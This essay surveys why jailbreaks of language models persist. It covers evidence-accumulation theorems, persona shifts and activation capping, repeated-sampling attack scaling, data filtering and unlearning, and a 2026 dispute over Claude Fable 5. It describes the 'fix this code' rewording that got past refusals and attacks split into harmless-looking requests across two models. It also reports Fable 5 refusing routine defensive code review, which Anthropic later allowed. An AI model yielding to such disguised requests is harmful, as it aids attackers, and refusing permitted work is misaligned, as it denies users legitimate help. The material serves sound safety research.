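Suppose the ill-behaved component starts with a weight of one in a million and each sentence of the prompt adds one nat of evidence for it. After n sentences, its log-odds are about −13.8 + n. The table also shows a model whose developers have cut the starting weight by another factor of a million.

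| Sentences in the prompt | Weight, starting at one in a million | Weight, starting at one in a million million |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0001% | 0.0000000001% |
| 10 | 2.2% | 0.000002% |
| 14 | 55% | 0.0001% |
| 19 | 99.4% | 0.02% |
| 28 | over 99.99% | 59% |
| 33 | over 99.99% | 99.5% |

The first model passes even odds at 14 sentences and 99% at 19. For the second, those figures are 28 and 33. A millionfold improvement in the model's unprompted behaviour therefore only doubles the length of prompt needed to reach even odds. (The theorem's formula gives 20 sentences for the first model when ε is 0.01, which is close to the 19 in the table.)

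Wolf and colleagues estimated α and β for Llama 2 models. Nobody can extract a true ill-behaved component from a model, so they instead used a copy of the 13-billion-parameter chat model, fine-tuned to show the unwanted behaviour. They estimated log 1/α at 18 to 30 and β at 5 to 20 nats per sentence. For agreeableness, the fitted values predicted that about three sentences would change the chat model's behaviour, which was close to what happened when they gave it text written by the fine-tuned copy. Placing an instruction to behave well before this text delayed the change by about one sentence.

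These experiments test agreeableness and views on immigration, which a model can express in a single sentence. They don't show that three sentences would get a model to provide pages of accurate technical instructions. The framework scores only the next sentence. It could score paragraphs instead, but α and β would then have different values.

Safety training may also raise β. The estimate for the chat model was about five times that for the same model before safety training. Wolf and colleagues conjecture that training makes bad behaviour rarer but also easier to tell apart from good behaviour. In the worked example, if the second millionfold cut in α also raised the evidence from one nat per sentence to five, the model would reach even odds after six sentences instead of 28, making it easier to jailbreak than before the cut.

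In the same framework, a fixed instruction at the start of every conversation lengthens the prompt needed for a jailbreak in proportion to the instruction's length. Over a multi-turn conversation, the model's earlier refusals count as evidence for the well-behaved component, so a user has to write more in total than in a single prompt. Choosing the best of n answers adds log n nats to the evidence required. If each sentence supplies one nat, choosing among 64 answers adds about four sentences to the prompt.

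### The assumptions behind the theorem

The result depends mostly on the assumption that each sentence supplies a fixed amount of evidence. If the first sentence supplies one nat, the second 1/2, the third 1/3, and so on, the total still grows without limit, but raising the ill-behaved component from one in a million to even odds takes about 560,000 sentences. If the evidence instead halves with each sentence, the total never exceeds two nats, and the component never gets past about seven in a million. Wolf and colleagues show that a weaker version of the theorem holds when the evidence decays slowly, as in the first case, but it does not cover the second.

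A component must also be persistent, meaning that its text stays recognisably ill-behaved as it continues. A model might instead write one harmful sentence in a million at random, whatever came before. The harmful behaviour would have a positive probability, but no prompt could raise it. The paper's abstract applies the result to "any behavior that has a finite probability" within the framework, and this example shows why that qualification matters. The example is artificial, since real models do respond to context, but how far their harmful outputs come from persistent components is an empirical question.

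The requirement that P₋ behave badly after every prompt is strict as well. Even a villain in a novel is sometimes polite.

Under the theorem, the weight of the ill-behaved component can approach 1 as the prompt gets longer. Any particular answer then becomes only about as likely as it is from that component alone. If the component answers a dangerous question correctly 10% of the time, the probability of getting a correct answer approaches 10%.

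The proof also builds its prompt by sampling text from the ill-behaved component. Anyone can write rude sentences to elicit a rude attitude, but an attacker who could write the right kind of text to elicit technical knowledge might already have that knowledge. The attacker could instead imitate how a knowledgeable and willing person writes without including the knowledge, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that such text would provide enough evidence.

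### A statistical argument about rewording

Su and colleagues reach a similar conclusion in a different way. They divide each prompt into a concept (what the prompt is about) and a query (how the request is phrased). In their model, an attacker can change only the query. They assume that the concept alone determines which answers are possible and that the query affects only their probabilities. This assumption fits encodings and translations well, but it is less clear that it fits rewriting a prompt in the past tense, which may turn a request for instructions into a question about history.

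For a harmful concept with n possible answers, the model's output is a list of n probabilities. It counts as jailbroken if the harmful answers together have a probability of at least p. Su and colleagues recommend a very small p, since someone who keeps asking needs only about 1/p attempts to get one harmful answer. They then prove that an attacker who can move the list of probabilities by a distance ε finds a jailbreak with a probability of at least

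1 − C × (1 − Φ(a))

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and a increases with ε and with the ratio of harmful to safe answers. C measures how tightly safety training has concentrated the model's outputs in the safe region beyond the attacker's reach. The probability is over the models that training might have produced, not over attempts to jailbreak one model.

If 1 − Φ(a) is 0.001 and C is 50, the attacker's chance is at least 95%. If C is 1,000, the bound is zero and guarantees nothing. Safety training tries to pack outputs into a very safe region, and the theorem allows an exception for this case, so its title, "Jailbreak is unavoidable", is too strong.

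The proof also assumes much of what is in dispute. It assumes that safety training leaves harmful answers among the possible ones, which Su and colleagues support with experiments in which other researchers got varied harmful answers to direct requests just by changing the sampling settings. It also assumes that rewording can move the output by ε towards the harmful answers, but Su and colleagues don't measure ε for any model. The framework doesn't cover conversations of several turns.

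If the penalty for moving away from the earlier model preserves harmful answers, then changing what the model must stay close to should help. They tested this by adding a safety instruction to the harmful prompts given to the earlier model during training, while leaving the prompts unchanged for the model being trained. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, the average success rate across ten attacks and the plain request fell from 42.0% with ordinary preference training to 37.0% with the change. On a second benchmark, it fell from 28.4% to 20.9%. A general helpfulness score fell from 6.8 to 6.6. So the penalty probably does help preserve harmful answers, but most of the attacks that worked before the change still worked after it.

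### Jailbreaks as a change of character

The mixture in the theorem can be pictured as a set of characters. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes pretraining as teaching a model to simulate many characters, including real people, fictional villains and imaginary computers. Later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant, and users mostly talk to that character. On this view, a jailbreak can work by making the model more likely to respond as a different character.

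In the discussion of *Jailbreaking is Empirical Evidence for Inner Misalignment and Against Alignment by Default*, a commenter argued that it makes no sense to ask whether a language model is aligned, because only characters have goals. In his view, when a prompt tells the model to play a character with no rules, the Assistant keeps its values but is no longer the one answering. He thought the same happens in long escalating conversations and with prompts full of invented compliant answers.

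The reply was that people need the whole system to be safe, whichever character is speaking. For that, training would have to produce a well-behaved Assistant, and the Assistant would have to stay in control when someone tries to displace it. On the persona reading, many jailbreaks are evidence only that the second condition fails. The commenter accepted this and agreed that current models don't meet that condition.

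Evidence from inside models supports this picture. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) had three open models with 27 to 70 billion parameters play 275 roles and recorded their hidden representations. They subtracted the average representation across the roles from the average for the default Assistant. A model's position along the resulting direction measures how far it is from its usual character. Roles such as consultant and reviewer are at the Assistant's end, and ghosts, bards and hermits are at the other end.

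Much of this direction seems to come from pretraining. When Lu and colleagues added it to two base models, the models more often described themselves as therapists or consultants and less often claimed a religious purpose. In a related finding cited by Marks and colleagues, fine-tuning GPT-4o on a narrow set of bad examples made it misbehave broadly. The internal feature that most strongly controlled this misbehaviour also responds to quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining documents, so the representations of such characters had remained after safety training.

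Lu and colleagues tested persona jailbreaks on the three models using 1,100 pairs of a role and a harmful question. The models gave harmful answers to 65.3% to 88.5% of the pairs, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% when they received only the question. Pushing the models' representations towards the Assistant made harmful answers much less common. The models then mostly engaged with the question and gave a harmless answer rather than refusing. When asked how to disrupt polluting companies, for example, a model playing an extremist suggested a boycott.

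Distance from the Assistant only roughly predicts harmful answers, though. In another test on Qwen 3 32B, the first turn gave the model a role and an unrelated question, and the second asked something harmful. The further the first turn had moved the model from the Assistant, the more often it gave a harmful answer, but the correlations were 0.39 to 0.52, which account for only about 15% to 27% of the variation. The angel and demon roles are about equally far from the Assistant, but the model was more willing to help with a crime when playing the demon.

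Models also leave their usual Assistant character when nobody is attacking them. In simulated conversations, coding and editing kept them close to the Assistant, but emotional disclosures and questions about the model's own nature moved them away. The latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in how close the model was to the Assistant, but only 10% of the change from the turn before. This doesn't fit neatly with a simple Bayesian account in which all the earlier text keeps its weight, though perhaps one pointed message carries more evidence than many ordinary ones.

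### Keeping a model in character

Lu and colleagues tried to hold models in place by adjusting their hidden representations as they write. With h the representation at some layer, v the Assistant direction and τ a threshold, the software makes the change

h ← h − v × min(h · v − τ, 0)

If the component of h along v, the direction towards the Assistant, is below τ, the software raises it to τ. Otherwise, it leaves h unchanged. They call this activation capping and applied it at 8 of the 64 layers of Qwen 3 32B and 16 of the 80 layers of Llama 3.3 70B, with τ set at about the Assistant's typical value.

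Capping cut the rate of harmful answers to persona jailbreaks by nearly 60%, without reducing overall performance on tests of instruction-following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. Given the starting rates, roughly a quarter to a third of the jailbreaks would still have worked. Lu and colleagues also chose the layers and threshold by their results on these same tests, which probably makes the method look slightly better than it is. None of the four tests measures whether a capped model can still write a convincing villain for a novelist, a task on which one would expect capping to hurt performance. Lu and colleagues describe current models as only "loosely" tethered to the Assistant.

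A capped model still turns text into probabilities over the next sentence, so Wolf and colleagues' theorem applies to it whenever the theorem's assumptions hold. The commenter suggested that capping might escape the theorem by adding control circuitry to the language model, but the circuitry would have to make one of those assumptions false, for instance by limiting how much evidence a prompt can supply for another character. Lu and colleagues didn't test whether capping does this.

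The persona reading doesn't cover every jailbreak. Marks and colleagues doubt that a machine-found string of odd characters makes the Assistant seem more willing to help. They suggest that such strings exploit bugs that spoil the model's portrayal of the Assistant, much as a character might act strangely because someone got the author drunk. Once the reply opens in a compliant way, the most likely continuation is also compliant. This explanation is plausible for strings that a program has tuned to produce such an opening, but "bug" could become a label for whatever the theory doesn't explain. Marks and colleagues say they are unsure how complete their account is.

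Even role-play jailbreaks fit a persona-based explanation less well than their name suggests. When Chowdhury and colleagues broke their role-play templates into parts, adding the persona raised harmful compliance much less than adding the scenario or the instructions about how to answer. Those other parts might imply a compliant character without naming one, but testing this would require a measure of character that doesn't depend on whether the jailbreak worked. The model's position along the Assistant direction could be that measure, if someone measured it for each part separately.

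*Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026) describes fine-tuning models to have evil, sycophantic or hallucinating characters, then testing them with prompts that evoke one of these traits without openly asking for a violation. In one example, the evil model gave usable malicious content when the request suited its character. This supports a link between character and jailbreaks, but because fine-tuning created the character, it is weak evidence of how easily a prompt can evoke one in an ordinary model.

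### The cost of finding the input

In the forum discussion, the same commenter first presented Wolf and colleagues' theorem as proof that developers can never fix jailbreaking, only make it harder. He wrote that a long enough prompt could make any behaviour with a probability above zero as close to certain as one liked. After rereading the paper, he withdrew the claim about arbitrarily high probability and said the real result was too complicated to summarise briefly. He was right to withdraw the claim, because the theorem concerns an average behaviour score, which approaches a limit γ that needn't be anywhere near −1.

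A critic in the same thread had objected that a model might give some outputs zero probability, or a probability too low for anyone ever to sample them. The usual final step of a language model gives every token a positive probability, although many systems discard the least likely tokens before sampling. Very low probabilities are the more serious objection, because if a well-trained model gives a dangerous answer a probability of 10⁻⁴⁰, that is effectively zero unless some prompt raises it. Whether any prompt does depends on the assumptions about mixtures.

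The theorem concerns new sentences from a component, so he understated the proof when he took it to show only that one can get a model to repeat something it has already said. But he was right that the proof starts from samples of the unwanted behaviour.

A model can be secure in practice even if a short jailbreak is guaranteed to exist, as long as finding it is hard enough. The correct key defeats any cryptographic system, but the system is still secure because nobody can find the key. A 128-bit key is only 16 bytes long, but there are about 3 × 10³⁸ possibilities. Developers need to make the search for jailbreaks hard enough too, and engineers in other fields often manage this.

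Wolf and colleagues partly answer this in an appendix. They prove that if the evidence per sentence doesn't vary too much, most sufficiently long samples from the ill-behaved component work as prompts, so someone with access to that component wouldn't have to search for one. With their estimates for agreeableness, a little over five sentences would be enough nine times out of ten. Knowing what ill-behaved text looks like therefore helps someone find a working prompt. The comparison with a key fails here, because nobody can guess the right key from knowing what most keys look like.

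It is unclear how much this helps an attacker against a commercial model. Outsiders can't sample from that model's ill-behaved component, and Wolf and colleagues' stand-in for the component was a fine-tuned copy of the model they were testing. If the component mostly reflects text that all models learn from, a different model could serve as the stand-in, and its prompts would be data-specific in Hu and colleagues' sense. If the component mostly reflects one training run, the attacker has to start again for each model. Chang and colleagues' experiments suggest that both are partly true.

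In theory, a developer could also prevent jailbreaks by making even the shortest one too long for the model to accept. The commenter thought this unpromising because the maximum prompt length has been growing much faster than the minimum length of a jailbreak.

### How success grows with the number of attempts

For attacks that simply keep trying, researchers can measure the cost. *Escaping Alignment* models an attacker who makes N random variations of a request and samples M answers to each. The chance that one answer is harmful is

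p = e^(−A − η/T)

up to a maximum of 1. A is a barrier that belongs to the request, η is an extra barrier that differs at random from one variation to the next, and T is the sampling temperature, which controls how random the model's choice of words is. The success rate is then

success(N, M) = average over requests of { 1 − [average over variations of (1 − p)^M]^N }

When an attacker retries every request in a benchmark, the share that succeeds at least once depends on how much the requests' chances of success vary, as well as on the average chance. Suppose half of the requests succeed on 1% of attempts and the other half on 0.01%. After 100 attempts at each request, the attacker has succeeded on 63% of the first half and 1% of the second, or 32% overall. After 10,000 attempts, the figures are 100%, 63% and 82%. If every request had the same average chance, about 0.5%, the attacker would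 have succeeded on practically all of them by then. The hard requests make the overall success rate rise more slowly.

This is also why the curve isn't a power law. Under a power law, ten times as many attempts would always cut the failure rate by the same factor. In experiments with 400 harmful requests on open models of 3 to 9 billion parameters, that factor grew with the number of attempts. The exponent rose from 0.1 at two attempts to above 2 between 100 and 1,000, where ten times as many attempts cut failures more than a hundredfold. Beyond that, some measured curves turn exponential. The paper attributes this to the benchmark's size, because once only the hardest of the 400 requests is left, the curve depends only on that request's chance of success per attempt. A larger set would contain harder requests and postpone the change.

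The model has five adjustable numbers for each language model. The researcher fitted them on up to 100 variations, then predicted the failure rate on two Qwen models at up to 10,000 variations, typically to within about 25% of the measured value. A developer could use such a fit to estimate a language model's resistance to a long attack from a short test.

The fits also show that later training raises the barrier. The base version of Qwen2.5 7B has almost no barrier, and a typical variation drew a response judged harmful about half the time. The chat version's fitted barrier corresponds to a rate of about 1%, so later training made such responses much rarer without eliminating them, as the reachability argument predicts. But the absolute rates are unreliable, because when people checked the main judge's verdicts on a smaller Qwen model, they agreed with only 14% of its harmful verdicts. A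 stricter judge gave lower rates, though the predictions held up about equally well.

Under stricter labels, as many as 43 of the 400 requests never produced a harmful answer. In the fitted model, these requests have high barriers that no attempt has crossed yet. But the formula assumes that every request has a positive chance of producing a harmful answer, so a good fit can't show that all of them are reachable. After 10,000 attempts, a barrier that would take a million attempts to cross looks the same as one that would take more than anyone could ever make.

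The formula also applies only to independent random variations, mostly noise added to the model's input vectors, so it doesn't describe an attacker who learns from failures. In Franco's tests of Claude models, rewriting requests based on the model's replies worked far more often than using fixed disguises. The formula may therefore greatly overstate how many tries such an attacker would need.

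## Removing the knowledge instead of refusing

Counting failed jailbreak attempts can't show whether a model lacks an answer or only rarely gives it. Researchers can create a model that lacks the answer by keeping the relevant text out of its training data. If jailbreaks work by reaching a capability that refusals leave in place, no prompt should extract the answer from that model.

### Filtering the text before training

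In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried this with biology relevant to bioweapons. They measured knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice test on fairly harmless facts that serve as a proxy for dangerous ones.

Their filter has two stages. The first searches every pretraining document for key terms, which a language model extracted from 24,453 documents on the subject. More than 90% of the pretraining documents contain fewer than two of these terms and go straight into the training set. In the second stage, a small classifier, trained on about 198,000 labelled documents, checks the rest and removes those it rates as hazardous. Running the classifier took less than 1% as much computation as training the model.

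The strictest version skipped the classifier and removed everything the search had flagged, which was 8.42% of the documents in the main part of pretraining and 9.36% in a shorter final phase that used more specialised text. In a milder version, the classifier reviewed the flagged documents from the final phase. It cleared nearly half of them and removed the rest, 4.96% of that phase's documents. The strict version therefore probably discarded a lot of ordinary science, which O'Brien and colleagues preferred to missing hazardous text.

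They then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens of filtered or unfiltered text. None had refusal training, so refusals can't explain a low score on the hazardous questions.

A model can score 46% on WMDP-Bio by always picking the longest answer, compared with 25% for guessing. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a second test that scores each possible answer without showing the model the others. The filtered models did no better than chance on this second test. On the multiple-choice questions, they did worse than the unfiltered model but retained some ability. Filtering caused no noticeable loss on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading.

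An experiment at Anthropic had a smaller effect. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Accuracy on hazardous questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. They call this a 33% reduction because they count only the accuracy above the 25% expected from guessing:

(33.7 − 30.8) / (33.7 − 25) = 0.33

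The drop is well outside the 0.4-point error margins, and scores on general knowledge, chemistry, biology and code did not fall significantly. But the unfiltered model scored only 8.7 points above chance, and filtering left two-thirds of that difference in place.

Chen and colleagues also found it hard to choose which documents to remove. They compared classifiers on synthetic documents that Claude had written. The most accurate was a large Claude model with written instructions on what to flag, but running it on the whole corpus would have cost too much, so they used it only to recheck documents that a smaller classifier had flagged. A model trained on the filtered corpus did slightly better on the hazardous questions than one trained without any filter. The researchers suspect that real web pages differed too much from the synthetic documents, which would mean the filter itself had a coverage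 problem.

*Shaping Capabilities with Token-Level Data Filtering*, a follow-up by researchers at Anthropic and Stanford, removes individual tokens from the training data instead of whole documents. It uses medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject. For a model with 1.8 billion parameters, it reports a 7,000-fold "compute slowdown" in medicine, which measures how much more training the filtered model would need to reach the same level as an unfiltered one. The model kept its abilities in related fields, and token filtering gave a better trade-off between removing medical knowledge and keeping other abilities than document filtering did. However, separating medicine from related fields is probably easier than separating the dangerous facts within a field from the useful ones.

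### Unlearning and attempts at recovery

Training a large model again from scratch is expensive, so many researchers have tried to remove knowledge from a finished one. This is called unlearning. One method reverses ordinary training, which adjusts the model's weights θ to reduce its prediction error L on a text:

ordinary training: θ ← θ − η∇L(θ)

unlearning by gradient ascent: θ ← θ + η∇L(θ)

Here ∇L is the direction in which the error grows fastest and η is the size of the step. Steps in that direction make the model worse at predicting the text it is supposed to forget. Other methods look for the weights or hidden representations that carry the knowledge and disrupt them.

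A low score after removal doesn't show that the knowledge is gone. Researchers check by attacking the model or training it a little further to see whether the knowledge returns. O'Brien and colleagues compared their filtered models with an unfiltered model they had treated with circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's representations of harmful text.

| Attempt at recovery | Filtered model | Unfiltered model with circuit breaking |
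|---|---|---|
| 16 example questions and answers in the prompt | Some resistance | Stronger resistance |
| GCG strings | Stronger resistance on average | Weaker resistance |
| Further training on unrelated Wikipedia text | No change | Protection soon fails |
| Further training on biothreat papers | Substantial resistance for up to 10,000 steps | Protection fails much sooner |
| A passage containing the answer in the prompt | Answers well | Resists answering |
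| Further training and a passage together | Protection fails | Protection fails |

The Wikipedia result is the clearest evidence that circuit breaking only made the model's knowledge harder to express. The added text had nothing to do with biological threats, so it could not have taught the model the answers, and the model must already have had them. The filtered models learned nothing about the subject from the same text.

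Training on biothreat papers is harder to interpret, because a model that improves may be learning the facts for the first time. The filtered models show how slowly a model acquires the knowledge when it starts with very little, so a model that regains it much faster probably never lost it. O'Brien and colleagues cite a series of studies in which at most a few hundred steps of further training undid safeguards added after pretraining. Chen and colleagues cite work in which unlearned knowledge came back or unlearning damaged useful abilities. So most of the methods tested so far seem to have suppressed knowledge but left much of it in the weights, though this doesn't rule out a better method.

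Filtering isn't permanent protection either. The longest attack took about 17 hours on two graphics processors, and O'Brien and colleagues concede that its 10,000 steps are not very many in absolute terms. They think good training text would be harder for an attacker to get than computing time. The dataset they used for the attack, together with its test questions, reportedly cost more than $200,000 to produce. They had also drawn the filter's list of terms from that dataset, so the filter suited the test unusually well. A developer who doesn't know in advance which facts an attacker will want can't expect as close a match.

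Chen and colleagues did not test whether further training could restore what their filter had removed.

### What remains when the facts are gone

The filtered models could still use hazardous information in the prompt. To test this, O'Brien and colleagues had a Claude model write 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers. The filtered models answered well when the prompt included the abstract. Filtering had removed certain facts but not the ability to read a scientific text and draw conclusions from it.

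This matters more for models that can search the web. O'Brien and colleagues note that someone whose model can find a passage could usually find it without the model, so the extra danger may be limited. That is a fair point when the answer is written in one place, but it is less reassuring when the answer has to be worked out from several sources, because a capable model might do that much better than the person asking.

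Circuit breaking helped here because it impaired the model's use of such passages. Combining it with filtering also protected better against example questions than filtering alone. O'Brien and colleagues also tried supplementing filtering with training on false documents about biological threats, but this often increased the models' scores on the hazardous questions. They suspect that the documents drew the models' attention to biology in general and helped them guess.

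Filtering also seems to work less well on a model's willingness to do harm. O'Brien and colleagues discuss two studies by other researchers that removed toxic or otherwise harmful text from pretraining data. After safety training, the resulting models were sometimes easier to jailbreak than models trained on unfiltered data. One hypothesis is that a model needs examples of harmful behaviour in its pretraining data to learn to recognise and refuse it. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that this applies to general tendencies, such as rudeness or compliance with harmful requests, but not to precise facts that appear in only a few documents. If they are right, filtering can keep a model from learning a known set of technical facts, but removing all unpleasant text could weaken the concept of harm that refusals depend on.

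### Harmful skills with harmless parts

Computer security is hard to filter because repairing a flaw and attacking it both draw on programming manuals, bug reports and knowledge of how memory works. To repair a flaw in a program, an engineer has to find it, understand what it lets an attacker do and check that the repair works, usually by running code that triggers the flaw. The same code could be the start of an attack on any computer that hasn't installed the repair.

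A developer could remove descriptions of particular attacks from the training data. This would probably make a model worse at attacking systems for a while, but a model that programs well could work out much of what was missing. Preventing that would mean removing much of what makes the model useful to programmers. This is an inference from how much attacking systems relies on ordinary programming skill, and neither *Deep Ignorance* nor the Anthropic experiment tested it on code. Chen and colleagues say it is an open question how far a developer can target only the harmful part of dual-use information in general.

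### The dispute over "fix this code"

In June 2026 this problem led to a confrontation between Anthropic and the US government. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. A less restricted version of the same model, Mythos 5, went to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) explains that Fable 5 passed certain risky requests to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8.

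Three days later the government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic disabled them for every customer. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the order, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). The letter did not detail the security concern, but Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it understood the cause to be a reported jailbreak. It described the technique as "essentially" asking the model to read a body of code and fix any flaws. Anthropic said the technique had exposed only a few minor, previously known vulnerabilities, which other public models could find without any bypass.

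Researchers at Amazon had written the report. Katie Moussouris, the head of a security company, read a copy that Anthropic had given her and described the tests in a blog post, which the programmer Simon Willison quoted at length (Willison, 2026). According to her account, the researchers gave the models open-source code with known vulnerabilities and new code with planted ones. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security issues but complied when they asked it to fix the code. The researchers then used several manual steps to turn its output into scripts that tested the repairs.

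Moussouris denied that this was a bypass. She called it the "find, fix, and test loop defenders run every day" and argued that nobody could remove the capability without making the model worse at fixing bugs. Willison agreed with her. In Moussouris's post she also called for the government to lift the controls, and she had signed an open letter to that effect, so she was a party to the argument as well as an expert witness. (She said that Anthropic was not paying her.)

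Amazon's concern sounded more serious in other accounts. *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (Axios, 2026) cites people familiar with the concern who said the technique let Fable write "proofs of concept", programs that demonstrate a flaw. Security teams also use such programs, and these may well have been the same scripts that Moussouris described as tests of the repairs. Kahn (2026) reports that she found the technique easy but thought Fable's value to defenders outweighed the risk of attackers using it.

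Both descriptions can be correct. If Anthropic intended to block the search for vulnerabilities, the second wording got past the block. If it intended to block only attacks, the mistake was refusing the first wording, and a programmer would want the model to comply with the second. Anthropic gave a similar account when it restored the model, writing that the technique had given access to something the safeguards blocked as a precaution, but that it "only involved routine defensive cybersecurity work".

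The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day, as DW reported. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that it said blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. It acknowledged that the classifier would also flag harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging (quoted in Build Fast with AI, 2026). This supports part of Moussouris's argument, since blocking the technique also blocked some ordinary work. But a classifier only controls which requests the model answers, so it can't show how removing the capability itself would affect the model's programming ability.

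Fable 5.1, which Anthropic released on 1 September, lets all users search for vulnerabilities in source code. Anthropic's policy therefore now allows the request that Fable 5 refused in June. Fable 5.1 still blocks the same search in compiled programs, where the source code isn't visible, because attackers are more likely to need that.

### One model, two sets of safeguards

A developer can restrict who may use a capability instead of removing it. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 have identical weights, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two models. Anyone can use Fable 5.1. Mythos 5.1 has looser safeguards for biology and computer security, and Anthropic gives direct access only to people and organisations it has vetted. At release, only certain US organisations had direct access, according to eWeek's *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* (2026).

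For computer security, the public version has two layers of protection besides the model's refusals. A probe reads the model's hidden representations and flags any conversation that seems related to the subject. A separate language model then examines those conversations, and its output and the probe's together determine which are blocked. On most interfaces, Opus 4.8 answers the blocked requests.

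The difference in what users get is large. With the safeguards off, Mythos 5.1 produced a working exploit in 245 of 250 trials on known flaws in an older version of Firefox, though the browser lacked some of its usual defences. In all of Anthropic's tests of this kind, Fable 5.1's classifiers consistently flagged the tasks, which then generally went to Opus 4.8. Anthropic therefore reports no separate results for Fable 5.1, the public version, and concludes that it offers no more help with cyberattacks than Opus 4.8. That conclusion holds for plainly worded tasks, but someone with bad intentions would disguise them.

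Over about 74 hours, the external testing company Trajectory Labs sent Fable 5.1 more than 6,500 requests and reported 11 possible breaks. Anthropic judged that one was a permitted repair. In the other ten, the testers had divided an attack into requests that each looked defensive or educational, without showing the model the target or the overall aim. Four of the ten led to a working exploit, but only after a second, less capable model had supplied the critical steps. Anthropic expects that weaker models could have produced similar results on their own, but did not report testing this.

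These four cases barely fit the definition of a jailbreak, because Anthropic's policy allowed each request. They are closer to the problem that a filter on training data would face, since the harm came from combining parts that were each harmless. A safeguard that judges one conversation at a time can't reliably detect a plan spread over several conversations and two models. Anthropic retains customer data for 30 days partly to investigate such attacks afterwards.

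By offering the same weights in two forms, Anthropic concedes that the public model still has the capability and that its refusals alone are not enough to withhold it. Anthropic had already said in June that perfect resistance to jailbreaks is probably not possible for any developer at present. It aims to make jailbreaks either narrow or hard to find.

The capability still appears hard to reach under this arrangement. Trajectory Labs found no universal jailbreak, and another company's automated attacker got useful information for only two of 200 harmful or dual-use questions. Anthropic wants defenders to have these skills, so it had a reason to keep them even if it could have filtered them out. Its choice to keep them is therefore not evidence that removal would have failed.

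For facts, O'Brien and colleagues suggest combining the two approaches. A developer could train a model without certain knowledge and give trusted users a database that the model can read it from. The public model would then have much less to reveal. This would not work as well for finding flaws in code, because a programming model would already have most of the skill needed.

Restricting access also requires the developer to keep the weights private. Anyone who downloads an open model can run it without the classifiers and train away its refusals. Filtering the pretraining data is one of the few protections that remain in the downloaded model. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI wrote that it had filtered the data for its 2025 open-weights model, especially for hazardous biosecurity knowledge. Stella Biderman, who had the original idea for *Deep Ignorance*, told the magazine that the large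 companies could easily afford such work but are too secretive for outsiders to know how much of it they do.
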